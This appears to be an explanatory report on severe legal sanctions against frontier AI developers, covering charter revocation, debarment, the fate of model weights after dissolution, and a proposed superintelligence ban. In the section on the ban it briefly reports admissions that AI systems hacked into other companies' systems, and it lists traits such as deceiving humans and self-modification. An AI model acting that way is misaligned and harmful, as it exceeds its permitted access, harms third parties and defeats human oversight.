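# Severe legal sanctions against AI developers: which exist, how often they are used, and whether they could deter

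## What is a severe sanction, and when is the threat of one credible?

A sanction is a penalty or restriction that a state or a court imposes on a company for something it did or is doing. The most familiar is a fine, which a large company can usually pay and then carry on much as before. A severe sanction can end a company, a product or a career. A court can dissolve the company, a regulator can order its main product off the market, a government can stop buying from it, and a judge can send its managers to prison.

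Ordinary fines have little effect on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, puts the company's valuation at over $850 billion. A $100 million fine would be about 0.01 percent of that. This ratio understates how much the fine would hurt, because a valuation is not cash. A sanction's severity depends on its effect rather than its legal name, since a fine or damages award can grow until the company cannot pay it, which would end the company as surely as a dissolution order.

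Sanctions also differ in purpose. Some punish a past wrong, and these usually require fault. Others protect the public from future harm. For example, a regulator can order a dangerous product off the market even if nobody is to blame for the danger, and can lift the order once the danger has gone. A third kind compensates the people harmed, with the amount based on their loss.

Two suits against OpenAI show the difference between seeking compensation and seeking protection. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager, allege that ChatGPT caused their son's suicide. MLex's *Matthew and Maria Raine* lists their claims, which include wrongful death and negligence, the usual routes to compensation. Florida is asking largely for protection. Its requests, listed in the Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, include an order that OpenAI comply with the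 state's consumer law and a bar on collecting minors' data without notice.

One measure can serve several purposes. US procurement rules allow debarment, a ban on new public contracts, only to protect the government, not to punish the company, but the company loses the same contracts whatever the purpose. Whether a measure is classed as protection or punishment matters more in court, where it affects what the government must prove and when the order has to end.

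### Who can impose what

Some officials can impose a severe sanction themselves, and the company must then go to court to undo it. Others have to persuade a judge first.

State attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the US states, mostly belong to the second group. The attorney general of the state that chartered a company can ask a court to dissolve it, while any attorney general can sue over what the company does to people in their own state. Florida filed the latter kind of suit on 1 June 2026, relying only on Florida law and basing the court's jurisdiction on the millions of Floridians who use ChatGPT. The state wants an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, and wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.

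Several federal agencies can act first and defend the decision later. The Commerce Department can send a single company a letter requiring an export licence for a named product. Agencies that buy goods and services can debar a supplier, and on national-security grounds they can exclude its technology from their systems and their contractors' work for them. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, generally works through settlements, hearings and lawsuits, so its orders come more slowly.

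Prosecutors can bring criminal charges against a company, its managers or both, and they can keep charges against a company pending while it carries out reforms. Private plaintiffs cannot prosecute, but they can ask a civil court for damages or an injunction, and the injunction they request can be drastic. On 12 November 2026 four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). The groups want a judge to stop all five from developing or deploying new models, Swenson reported for the Associated Press (*Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026).

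Outside the United States, the European Commission enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and can fine a provider or require it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. National regulators also have powers; data protection authorities in EU countries, for example, can forbid a company to process personal data. A foreign regulator cannot dissolve an American company, but it can bar the company from its market. According to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026), SpaceX warned investors about the EU's AI Act alongside the frontier-AI laws of California and New York.

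### Where the developers are incorporated

An American corporation owes its existence to a charter, a document filed with one state, which need not be a state where the company operates. Delaware is the usual choice. According to Delaware Corporate Law's *Facts and Myths*, a state government page, 67.7 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, are incorporated there. Delaware law governs these companies' internal affairs, such as the duties directors owe to stockholders, but does not shield them from regulation elsewhere. In the state's example, a Delaware corporation with mines in ten other states must obey the mining laws of all ten.

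Among the states, only the one that chartered a corporation can end its legal existence. Any other state can regulate what the company does within its borders and, at most, bar it from doing business there.

OpenAI has the most complicated structure, a nonprofit that controls a business. Both the nonprofit, OpenAI Foundation, and the business, OpenAI Group PBC, are Delaware corporations. A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with the stockholders' returns. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation's stake was 26 percent when the arrangement took effect in October 2025, compared with Microsoft's 27 percent. The Foundation nevertheless appoints every director of the business and can replace them at any time.

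Delaware has additional power over OpenAI because the company's parent is a nonprofit. The state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's as "all of humanity". Attorney General Kathy Jennings used that role to obtain commitments before allowing the new structure. On safety and security, directors of the business may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's safety committee can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Jennings's office also receives advance notice of significant governance changes.

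Anthropic is also a Delaware public benefit corporation headquartered in San Francisco, but it has no nonprofit parent. Delaware's attorney general therefore has the powers of a chartering state over Anthropic, but not the additional role of guardian of a charity. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its planned stock market listing, describes a trust that can elect a majority of the board and whose trustees are financially disinterested. The directors must balance the stockholders' interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Under Delaware's corporation statute, only stockholders with a minimum holding can sue over how the directors strike that balance.

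Google and SpaceX develop AI inside larger groups. Google LLC is a Delaware company, according to Alphabet's *Subsidiaries of the Registrant* (2026), and so is its parent, according to Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026). SpaceX is a Texas corporation, according to its *Preliminary Prospectus* (2026). It acquired its AI business, then a Nevada corporation called X.AI Holdings Corp., under its *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026), signed on 31 January. The business has since changed its name twice, most recently to SpaceXSI, as Chu (2026) reported in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*. Meta's defendant in the November lawsuit is the listed parent, Meta Platforms, Inc., rather than a separate company.

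If a court dissolved only the AI subsidiary of a larger corporate group, the parent company might rehire the staff and start again. A sanction on the parent would be harder to escape, but it would also harm businesses unrelated to the offence. In SpaceX's case, those include launching government satellites.

### Four tests

A sanction can exist in law for a century without giving any company reason to worry. Four tests help in judging how much a sanction matters to a frontier developer.

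1. Is there legal authority now? Some official or court must hold the power under a law already in force, and the power must extend to a company of this kind. Bills and proposals do not count.
2. What must the government or the plaintiff prove? A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. In a civil suit the plaintiff generally has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. An agency acting on national-security grounds may need little more than a reasoned finding of risk.
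3. How fast can the sanction take effect? A Commerce Department letter binds the company when it arrives, while a contested lawsuit with appeals can last for years. AI products change much faster than that. The Florida Attorney General dates OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to March 2026 and its successor, GPT-5.5, to April. A judgment about either model, two years on, might concern a product that nobody sells any more.
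4. Has anyone used it against a large solvent company? Shell companies and bankrupt firms seldom put up much of a fight, and few people miss them. Their cases reveal little about how officials would treat a company with thousands of employees, millions of customers and excellent lawyers.

The fourth test needs some care. If a power has never been used, officials may not dare to use it, but the power may also be new, or companies may have given in before anyone had to use it.

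### When a threat is credible

A sanction can deter a company only if the company believes it might be imposed. A threat is credible when the target believes the threatener can carry it out and would still choose to do so when the time came. The second condition is harder to meet for severe sanctions, because they tend to hurt many people besides the offender.

Suppose a regulator forbids a developer from releasing a model before an outside safety test, and threatens to close the company if it disobeys. The developer first chooses whether to wait or release. If it releases, the regulator then chooses whether to close the company or allow the release. The numbers below are invented, and a higher number means a better result for the side it belongs to.

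| Outcome | Developer | Regulator |
|---|---|---|
| The developer waits for the test | 6 | 5 |
| The developer releases, the regulator lets it pass | 10 | −5 |
| The developer releases, the regulator closes the company | −100 | −20 |

Closure lowers the regulator's payoff by 20 because employees lose their jobs, customers lose a service they rely on, and people blame the official who ordered it.

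The developer first predicts how the regulator would respond to a release. The regulator would get −5 for letting the release pass and −20 for closing the developer down, so it would let the release pass. The developer therefore expects 10 for releasing and 6 for waiting, and it releases. A harsher punishment would not change this, because the regulator would still prefer −5 to −20 even if closure meant a loss of 1,000 for the developer instead of 100.

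Suppose the regulator has a milder sanction, an order to withdraw the one model, which leaves the regulator at −2 and the developer at −10. After a release, the regulator will issue the order because it prefers −2 to the −5 it would get by not acting. The developer foresees this and waits, since waiting gives it 6. In this example, the mild sanction deters a release that the extreme one would not.

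Real companies cannot be sure of a regulator's preferences, and their doubt helps the regulator deter them. A developer that weighs each outcome by its probability would wait if it put the chance of closure above about 4 percent. A regulator that deals with many companies also has a reason to carry out one threat, even if doing so leaves it worse off in that case, so that the others believe its next one. Legislators can also remove the regulator's choice by making the sanction automatic.

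How much a party stands to lose by carrying out a threat also depends on who makes it. Delaware Corporate Law lists annual taxes on companies chartered in Delaware among the state's top sources of income, and says predictable law is a main reason companies choose the state. Revoking a famous company's charter could put both that income and the law's predictability at risk, so a developer has reason to doubt that Delaware would do it. Florida has less to lose from a court order against a company in San Francisco. The groups behind the November lawsuit have even less to lose, although a judge has to make the decision in their case.

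Frazier (2025), a law scholar, argues more broadly in *Why OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* that the attorneys general no longer have the resources or the political will to hold large companies to account. Frazier proposes that Congress charter frontier developers instead.

OpenAI's restructuring counts partly against that view. The company first proposed to remove the nonprofit from control of the business. The Delaware Department of Justice says OpenAI gave up that plan after prompting from Jennings and from California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. The department is describing its own success, but OpenAI also reports nearly a year of talks with the two offices. It is less clear how much the pressure achieved. Page Hedley, a former employee who had campaigned against the plan, told Frazier in May 2025 that the change had "little impact" on the campaigners' concerns,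 but Jennings did not announce the detailed safety commitments until October. The attorneys general never needed to threaten closure, because they could object to a transaction that OpenAI wanted. Like the withdrawal order in the example, an objection would have had far smaller drawbacks for them than closure.

### The main severe sanctions

| Sanction | What it does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
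| Charter revocation | Ends the corporation's legal existence | A state court, at the state's request |
| Debarment | Bars the company from new public contracts for a set period | A government agency |
| Supply-chain exclusion | Keeps a supplier's technology out of an agency's systems and its contractors' work for it | A US agency, on national-security grounds |
| Is-informed letter | Makes one company seek an export licence for a named product | The US Commerce Department |
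| Withdrawal or recall | Takes a model off the market | A regulator, such as the European Commission |
| Injunction | Orders the company to do or stop doing something | A court |
| Model deletion | Makes the company destroy a trained model | A court or agency, often through a settlement |
| Consent decree | Turns a settlement into a court order | A court, with the parties' agreement |
| Break-up order | Makes the company sell or separate part of its business | A court or competition authority |
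| Very large fines and damages | Take money on a scale that threatens the business | A court or regulator |
| Criminal prosecution | Exposes the company to conviction and its managers to prison | Prosecutors, then a criminal court |

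## Can a state dissolve an AI company?

A state can legally dissolve an AI company through the courts. Delaware can ask a court to end the legal existence of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and Texas can do the same to SpaceX. But courts have hardly ever dissolved a large, healthy business, and a developer's models could well continue to exist after the company is dissolved.

### Revoking a charter in Delaware

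Section 284 of Delaware's corporation law sets out the procedure (FindLaw, *Delaware Code Title 8. Corporations § 284. Revocation or forfeiture of charter*). The attorney general starts the case by filing a complaint in the Court of Chancery, which specialises in business disputes and sits without a jury. The complaint must allege "abuse, misuse or nonuse" of the corporation's powers, privileges or franchises (a franchise is a right granted by the state). Nonuse would not apply to a working company.

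Section 284 does not define "abuse" or "misuse". In *Young v. National Association for the Advancement of White People*, a 1954 case about a segregationist group, the Court of Chancery suggested that serious crimes that a corporation's agents repeatedly commit in the course of their duties could amount to misuse. On that reading, a single accident would probably not be enough, but a series of crimes that managers knew about might be. The section does not require a prior conviction, and the lower civil standard of proof would apply.

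If the court revokes the charter, it can appoint a receiver, an outsider who takes control of the company, sells what it owns, pays its debts and distributes anything left to the stockholders. The court can also make any order it considers "just and equitable" about the company's affairs and assets. Delaware law generally keeps a dissolved corporation in existence for three more years so that it can sue, answer lawsuits and settle its accounts.

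Section 1801 of California's Corporations Code gives a company more chances to avoid dissolution. The attorney general can sue to dissolve a California corporation that has seriously violated the statutes regulating corporations or fraudulently abused its powers. If the company could correct the problem itself, the attorney general must first give it 30 days' notice. The court can also choose a milder remedy than dissolution.

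New York's grounds for dissolution are wider than Delaware's. Section 1101 of its Business Corporation Law covers a company that does business in a persistently fraudulent or illegal manner, which would better fit a long-running consumer fraud. The judge still has discretion over whether to dissolve the company, and must treat the public interest as paramount.

Ohio is stricter in that its courts must dissolve a corporation once the state proves it has broken the law under which it was created. The state's Supreme Court held this in 1988, when it dissolved a company whose founding papers carried two forged signatures. The attorney general can still decide not to sue.

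### From royal writ to state law

States revoke a company's charter through an action descended from quo warranto (Latin for "by what authority"), a writ that English kings used to make people and towns prove their right to the privileges they exercised. *Quo Warranto in the Aftermath of Loper Bright* (Hall, 2026), a law student's survey, traces the writ from Edward I to American courts. Henry VIII gave the attorney general the sole right to seek it, and most American states still follow that rule. Charles II used it against the City of London, and in 1683 the King's Bench declared the city's corporate status forfeit to the king.

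The US Supreme Court nearly ended the practice in America in 1819, when it held that New Hampshire could not rewrite Dartmouth College's royal charter because the charter was a contract. Legislatures avoided this limit by writing a right to amend or revoke into new charters, statutes and constitutions. Hall cites a count of 49 states, plus the District of Columbia, that had laws allowing revocation by 1995. Noonan (2012) writes in *The Case for a Federal Corporate Charter Revocation Penalty* that all fifty states have such laws and virtually never use them.

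Part of the reason is that charters changed. Early charters named a single line of business, and a company that strayed outside it violated its charter. States that wanted incorporation fees then began to offer charters for any lawful purpose. New Jersey loosened its law in 1891, and according to Noonan, 95 percent of the country's large corporations had moved there within ten years. Delaware later copied the policy and overtook New Jersey. A company with such a broad charter can hardly exceed its purpose, so a modern case for dissolution has to rest on lawbreaking.

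OpenAI's and Anthropic's businesses are partial exceptions because they are public benefit corporations, whose charters name a public purpose. An attorney general could argue that a developer had misused its charter by acting against that purpose. The argument would be new, and the company would reply that Delaware law leaves it to stockholders to challenge how directors balance their duties.

Hall thinks courts may now be more receptive to quo warranto. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to federal agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes, and Hall reads this as an invitation to the states to take up their old powers. The connection is weak, because although *Loper Bright* made federal regulation harder to defend, state attorneys general already had the power to seek revocation, and the decision doesn't change the reasons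 they stopped using it.

### Companies chartered in another state

A state can bar a company chartered elsewhere from doing some or all business there, which is called ouster. In 1936 Ohio sought the complete ouster of Buhl Optical, a Delaware company that was practising optometry through its shops. Ohio did not let corporations practise a licensed profession. The state's Supreme Court barred Buhl only from optometry, and held that a Delaware charter could not give the company rights that an Ohio corporation lacked.

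Complete ouster from California would hurt OpenAI and Anthropic badly, because they would have to move their San Francisco headquarters and persuade thousands of people to follow. Most other states have less leverage, because a developer with no office in a state can still serve customers there over the internet. The US Constitution also limits how far a state can obstruct interstate commerce, and the Supreme Court struck down some aggressive state actions against business trusts for that reason. A partial ouster like Buhl's, aimed at one unlawful activity, would be easier to defend in court and would do the state much less harm.

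### Cases that ended in dissolution

In the most famous dissolution, *People v. North River Sugar Refining Co.* (1890), New York's highest court revoked the charter of a company that had handed control of its business to the Sugar Trust, a combination of refiners formed to limit competition. The judges called the penalty "corporate death". They wrote that a corporation's life is "less than that of the humblest citizen", but that it holds great accumulations of property and should not be destroyed without clear and abundant reason. Hall quotes the "humblest citizen" remark as an example of how severe courts once were, although the full sentence argues for restraint. The court also required a serious offence that harmed or threatened the public.

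The judgment had little effect on the sugar business. The refiners reorganised as a New Jersey corporation, the American Sugar Refining Company, and then bought most of their remaining competitors. In 1895 the US Supreme Court refused to undo those purchases.

Nebraska dissolved a member of a distillers' trust in the same year as the North River case, according to H2O's *Corporate Death Penalty* (2024), a casebook note. In 1892, Ohio's Supreme Court was more lenient with a larger company. It ordered Standard Oil of Ohio to leave John D. Rockefeller's oil trust but let it keep its charter.

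Ohio's judges were harsher with Capital City Dairy, which made margarine. The company coloured it to look like butter, failed to label it clearly and turned away state inspectors. It argued that the state should prosecute it under criminal law instead of revoking its charter. In 1900 the court answered that a small fine would not deter a company "possessed of ample means and conducting a large business". It revoked the charter because the violations were "persistent, defiant, and flagrant", and the US Supreme Court upheld the judgment two years later. In a 1901 case against a savings company that had issued illegal certificates, the Ohio court said that it did not matter whether the company had intended to mislead anyone.

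The largest business on the list may be Rubert Hermanos, a sugar company in Puerto Rico. Congress had limited agricultural corporations on the island to 500 acres each, and Rubert Hermanos held 12,188. The limit dated from 1900, but the island's legislature didn't create a court action to enforce it until the 1930s, when the politics had changed. Puerto Rico's Supreme Court revoked the company's charter without anyone having to show that the extra land had harmed a particular person. It also appointed a receiver to run the business until a final settlement, and the US Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in 1942.

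Delaware's best-known recent case concerned Backpage, a website that carried advertisements for prostitution, some of them involving children. In 2018 the Court of Chancery cancelled the certificates of the companies behind it. They were limited liability companies, so the court relied on a provision parallel to section 284. Federal agents had seized the site seven months earlier, Backpage had already pleaded guilty to crimes, and the business had stopped operating.

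### Petitions and lawsuits that failed

Campaigners have asked several times for much larger companies to be dissolved. In 1998 a coalition petitioned California's attorney general to revoke the charter of Union Oil Company of California, the main business of the oil company Unocal. The coalition alleged repeated environmental violations and complicity in human-rights abuses in Burma and Afghanistan. The attorney general declined to sue, and the petitioners could not compel a suit. In an earlier case that Hall describes, Californians argued that the attorney general's monopoly on quo warranto suits denied them equal protection of the law, but a state appeals court rejected the argument.

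After a 2010 explosion killed 29 miners at a Massey Energy coal mine in West Virginia, campaigners similarly asked Delaware's attorney general to revoke the company's charter. The attorney general did not sue, and a competitor bought Massey in 2011. In a stockholders' case about the sale that year, a Delaware judge wrote that the state's law does not charter lawbreakers, a principle that is often quoted, but the judge allowed the sale to go ahead.

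New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued in 2020 to dissolve the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group chartered in New York, alleging that its leaders had spent its money on themselves. The group filed for bankruptcy in Texas to avoid the suit, but a judge there dismissed the filing. In 2022 Joel Cohen, the judge in the New York case, dismissed the dissolution claims. He took the allegations of self-dealing seriously, but reasoned that dissolution would further punish the alleged victims, the association and its members, and that milder remedies were available. The rest of the case went to trial, and in 2024 a jury found the association and its former chief, Wayne LaPierre, liable.

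James came closer against the Trump Organization, the family business of Donald Trump. In September 2023 Justice Arthur Engoron found that it had committed fraud by inflating the value of its properties, and ordered the cancellation of its New York business certificates. An appeals court put that order on hold within weeks. Engoron withdrew it himself in his final decision in February 2024, because a court-appointed monitor and a compliance director would be watching the company, which made cancellation unnecessary. H2O attributes the change more broadly to a low risk of future fraud. In August 2025 the appeals court threw out the financial penalty, by then about $500 million with interest, as excessive, but left the monitoring and other restrictions in place. James appealed to the state's highest court.

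In both of James's cases, the judge was dealing with a serious wrong and could order a less destructive remedy than dissolution. A judge deciding whether to dissolve an AI developer would probably have the same choice.

### How often has it happened?

There is no official count of such dissolutions. Hall cites a 2005 survey by Charlie Cray and Lee Drutman. Its examples of corporate "executions" include companies that laid railway track late, served polluted water or refused to remove a president convicted four times in a year of selling illegal alcohol. Most of these offences are minor compared with those that large companies have since survived.

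Among the cases described here, only North River, Rubert Hermanos and perhaps Capital City Dairy involved a large, solvent business that was still operating. The latest of these cases ended in 1942. Some companies have since collapsed for legal reasons, such as the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after its criminal conviction, but no court had ordered them to dissolve.

The list is incomplete. Hall deliberately covers only a few states, with most of the cases from Ohio, and relies on published opinions. Uncontested cases and trial-court orders often produce no published opinion, so the true number of dissolutions must be higher. The list is much less likely to omit a large, well-known modern company, because its dissolution would have been national news. There is therefore fairly good evidence that states rarely revoke the charters of important companies, but poor evidence of how often they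 revoke charters overall.

### What would happen to a frontier developer

If Delaware's attorney general sued an AI developer incorporated there, alleging that its managers had repeatedly broken the law, the company could contest the suit and appeal to the state's Supreme Court. It could go on training and selling models in the meantime unless a judge ordered otherwise. But lenders, customers and staff would know that it might not survive, and some would leave. Much of the damage could come before any judgment, and the company would suffer it even if it won.

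If the state wins and the court appoints a receiver, the most valuable asset the receiver controls will probably be the model's weights, the numbers produced by training. The weights are computer files, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. Section 284 does not require anyone to destroy them, and a receiver who has to pay creditors has a strong reason to sell them.

Suppose a hypothetical developer owes $60 billion. Sold as a working business, with its weights and most of its staff, it would bring $100 billion, enough to repay its creditors in full and leave $40 billion for its stockholders. Without the weights, the remaining assets would bring only $40 billion, so the creditors would lose a third of their money and the stockholders would get nothing. The creditors, including banks, landlords and cloud providers that broke no law, would therefore all ask the court to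 keep the model intact.

The receiver would probably also keep the service running for a while, as the receiver of Rubert Hermanos did with its sugar business. Hospitals, banks and software companies may depend on the model and need time to replace it. The model could therefore remain in use for months after the company was dissolved.

A research team could move together to another laboratory or found a new one, because California does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Trade-secret law would forbid them to take the weights or the code, but they would keep their knowledge. The receiver could transfer some customer and computing contracts to a buyer. Other contracts would end, and the other parties to them would become creditors of the company.

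Section 284 does not prevent a competitor from buying the weights, or the old investors from bidding for them through a new corporation. The sugar refiners' business quickly reappeared under another charter. Competition authorities might object to a sale to a large rival, and the Court of Chancery could use its power to make "just and equitable" orders to bar the old managers from bidding. It is uncertain whether that power extends to destroying weights worth billions when innocent creditors want them sold.

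Winding up the company could even make its model more dangerous, because the weights need constant protection from theft and the engineers who protect them would be looking for other jobs. If the developer had already published the weights, dissolution would not affect copies that others had downloaded.

OpenAI's structure complicates dissolution because its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and its business have separate charters. If a court dissolved only the business, the Foundation could set up another company. If it dissolved only the Foundation, someone would have to decide who inherits its right to appoint the business's directors.

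Dissolution suits a company with no legitimate business left, like Backpage. If the worry is a particular model, dissolving the company punishes thousands of people and may leave the model in use under a new owner.

### Proposals for a stronger penalty

Noonan wants Congress to let federal courts revoke a corporation's state charter when it is repeatedly convicted of serious crimes. Noonan's main example is the oil company BP. An explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005, its pipelines spilled oil in Alaska, and in 2010 the Deepwater Horizon disaster killed 11 more. BP paid fines after the earlier incidents and kept operating. The BP subsidiary that owned the refinery was a Maryland corporation, but Maryland had suffered none of the harm and stood to lose revenue if BP moved its charter elsewhere.

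Noonan's figures suggest that Delaware would have lost little revenue by dissolving a single company. At the time, a corporation paid the state at most $150,000 a year, or 0.02 percent of the more than $750 million that corporate licences brought in. The greater risk to revenue is that other companies would see the revocation and leave too, which federal prosecutors would not have to worry about.

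Noonan's proposal would also address the sugar refiners' trick by barring guilty officers and directors from rebuilding the condemned company, while protecting its other employees. Its weakness for AI is that it requires repeated convictions, so a developer with a clean record could not be dissolved under it even after causing a catastrophe. Federal judges already have a similar but narrow power. Under the sentencing guidelines, they can fine an organisation everything it owns if it operated mainly for a criminal purpose, which no frontier developer comes close to doing.

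*Reconstituting Corporate Power & Accountability* (Braman, Gabaldon and Cho, 2025) proposes a less destructive sanction. States would prosecute companies under state criminal law. After a conviction or a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors drop the charges if the company meets set conditions, the company would have to conduct all its business in the state through a public benefit corporation. The state would write terms into that corporation's charter. A state could impose this requirement even on a company chartered elsewhere, because it would be a condition of doing business there. Officials would have less reason to avoid using it because the company would survive.

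For OpenAI and Anthropic, however, the conversion itself would change little, since both already run their businesses as public benefit corporations. The effect would depend on the new terms. A clause requiring outside approval before each release could matter a great deal, while a general promise to benefit humanity would repeat what their charters already say. The change of form would affect Google and Meta more. As with Noonan's plan, prosecutors would first need a criminal case.

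The most drastic proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, now before Congress as Senate bill 5493. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it on 3 September 2026, pointing to recent admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their AI had hacked into other companies' systems, and introduced it on 23 September. According to Sanders's office (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*), the bill would also hold developers to their past promises to stop if their models outpaced their safeguards.

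The bill would make it illegal to build or deploy superintelligence, which it defines as any system that either outperforms humans at most kinds of mental work or could devise and execute a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). Work on any system trained with 10^25 or more computing operations would also have to pause until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

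A developer could break the ban well before building superintelligence, because the bill also forbids systems that show any one of six "precursor" traits. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions systems that help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify their own functions. Another trait is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research.

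*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, promised "the corporate death penalty" for companies that violate the ban or the pause, or try to, and prison for individuals. It does not explain how a federal penalty would end a corporation that exists under state law. The summary dates from the September announcement, three weeks before the bill itself, and press accounts of the introduced version gave more prominence to the prison terms. In an ordinary dissolution, a company's model weights could be sold to the highest bidder. The summary addresses this gap by having the new department supervise the destruction of any superintelligent system.

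The trigger has drawn the sharpest criticism. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), from the libertarian magazine Reason, points out that a precursor is any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, and that the sponsors' own press release describes current models as able to automate AI research and hack into computers. By that description, the leading developers would break the law the day it took effect. The article also objects that the ban punishes companies for harm that has not happened. Supporters can answer that if the harm is the loss of human control, a ban that waits for it would come too late.

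The threat is also weaker because the trigger is so broad. A government that had to dissolve every leading American developer would face an enormous economic loss, and the developers would know it. Enforcing the law against only one of them would invite accusations of favouritism. Refusing a federal charter might be a more believable sanction, because a department that grants permission to build advanced AI could presumably refuse it to a single company and leave the rest of that company's business alone. Frazier's proposal for federal charters has the same advantage.

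Some people who work on AI support the ban, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind quoted in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach" was needed. Others object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

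Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. It will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. In November, Casar was already discussing a "skinny bill" for the next Congress, limited to recursive self-improvement (AI that designs and builds better AI), and thought it might win some Republican votes.

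## Can a government bar an AI developer from public contracts?

The US government can bar an AI developer from public contracts in two ways. The first, debarment, covers new contracts with the whole executive branch and usually follows fraud or a serious breach of contract. The second is supply-chain exclusion, which the Pentagon used against Anthropic in March 2026 after the company refused to drop two limits on military use of its AI models.

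### How debarment works

The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main rulebook for buying goods and services, lets a designated official in each agency debar a supplier. A conviction or civil judgment for fraud, bribery, price-fixing or a similar offence is enough. Without one, the official can still act if the evidence shows that the company more likely than not seriously violated a government contract. The official can also debar a company for any other cause so serious that it affects the company's "present responsibility".

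A company has "present responsibility" if the government can trust it now. A company that has dismissed the wrongdoers, repaid the money and tightened its controls can argue that it meets this test, even if it has just pleaded guilty. An official who accepts the argument should not debar the company, since debarment is not meant as a punishment.

Suspension is quicker than debarment and temporary, and agencies use it while an investigation or prosecution is under way. A company becomes ineligible as soon as the agency sends it a notice of suspension or proposed debarment, and it then has 30 days to reply. A debarment generally lasts no more than three years. Existing contracts can continue, and an agency head who has a compelling reason can give an excluded company a new one.

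Many companies avoid exclusion by signing an administrative agreement with the agency. The company typically promises an ethics programme, regular reports and an outside monitor for several years, and a breach gives the agency a new reason to debar it. Much of the bargaining now happens before the agency sends any notice. In *Suspension And Debarment*, Robbins and Nguyen (2025) draw on their experience as former debarring officials to describe these early talks, and they report that companies improve their controls partly because they fear a notice. Low exclusion numbers therefore do not prove that the threat is weak.

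The catch-all ground matters most for AI developers. An official could argue that releasing a dangerous model shows a lack of responsibility, even if it involved no fraud or breach of contract. The developer could answer that argument by fixing the problem.

### How many are excluded, and who they are

A committee of debarring officials from across the government reports yearly totals to Congress. It listed about 1,000 suspensions, 2,200 proposed debarments and 1,900 debarments for fiscal 2014. By fiscal 2020, those totals had fallen to about 400, 1,300 and 1,250. The committee counts actions, so a company that an agency suspends, proposes for debarment and then debars in the same year appears three times. Its reports are also slow. The one for fiscal 2023, which ended on 30 September 2023, came out on 31 December 2024.

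Robbins and Nguyen instead use SAM.gov, the government's public database of contractors, and count each excluded person or company once. They cover only a group of major agencies. Their total for fiscal 2025 was 258, according to a summary by Robbins (2025), also titled *Suspension And Debarment*. That was 38 percent below the previous year's 415 and the lowest in the study's ten years. The gap between 258 and the committee's thousands doesn't show a collapse, because the two methods count different things and include different agencies.

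Both totals include individuals, such as officers of excluded firms, as well as companies. Robbins and Nguyen find that agencies exclude small American firms far more often than large ones. They generally treat a firm as small if it has fewer than 100 employees or annual revenue below $10 million, and they warn that classifying firms takes some judgment. Small firms vastly outnumber large ones, so the imbalance does not prove that agencies favour large firms.

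The numbers may already be rising again. *Understanding Procurement-Based Suspension and Debarment in Federal Contracting* (McAdams, Elling and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Small Business Administration suspended nearly 7,000 Minnesota borrowers over suspected fraud at the end of 2025. Weeks later it suspended more than 1,000 firms from a contracting programme for small disadvantaged businesses. Both actions came after the fiscal 2025 count closed, and they are weak evidence of how an agency would treat a company the size of Google.

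### Are the largest contractors too big to debar?

Critics say the government depends too much on its largest suppliers to ever debar them. A standard example is the German engineering company Siemens, which pleaded guilty in 2008 to breaking American accounting and internal-control rules in a worldwide bribery case and paid about $1.6 billion to American and German authorities. The Pentagon's logistics agency declared it a responsible contractor at the time of the plea. The World Bank was somewhat tougher. Siemens agreed to stay out of the bank's tenders for two years, and the bank debarred Siemens's Russian subsidiary for four.

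BAE Systems, a British arms maker, pleaded guilty in 2010 to making false statements to the US government about its efforts to prevent bribery. It paid a $400 million fine but kept its eligibility for American contracts. There was a reasonable argument for sparing BAE's American business, which is run separately from its parent and had not committed the offence. Neither company pleaded guilty to bribery itself, a plea that could have triggered mandatory exclusion from public contracts in the European Union.

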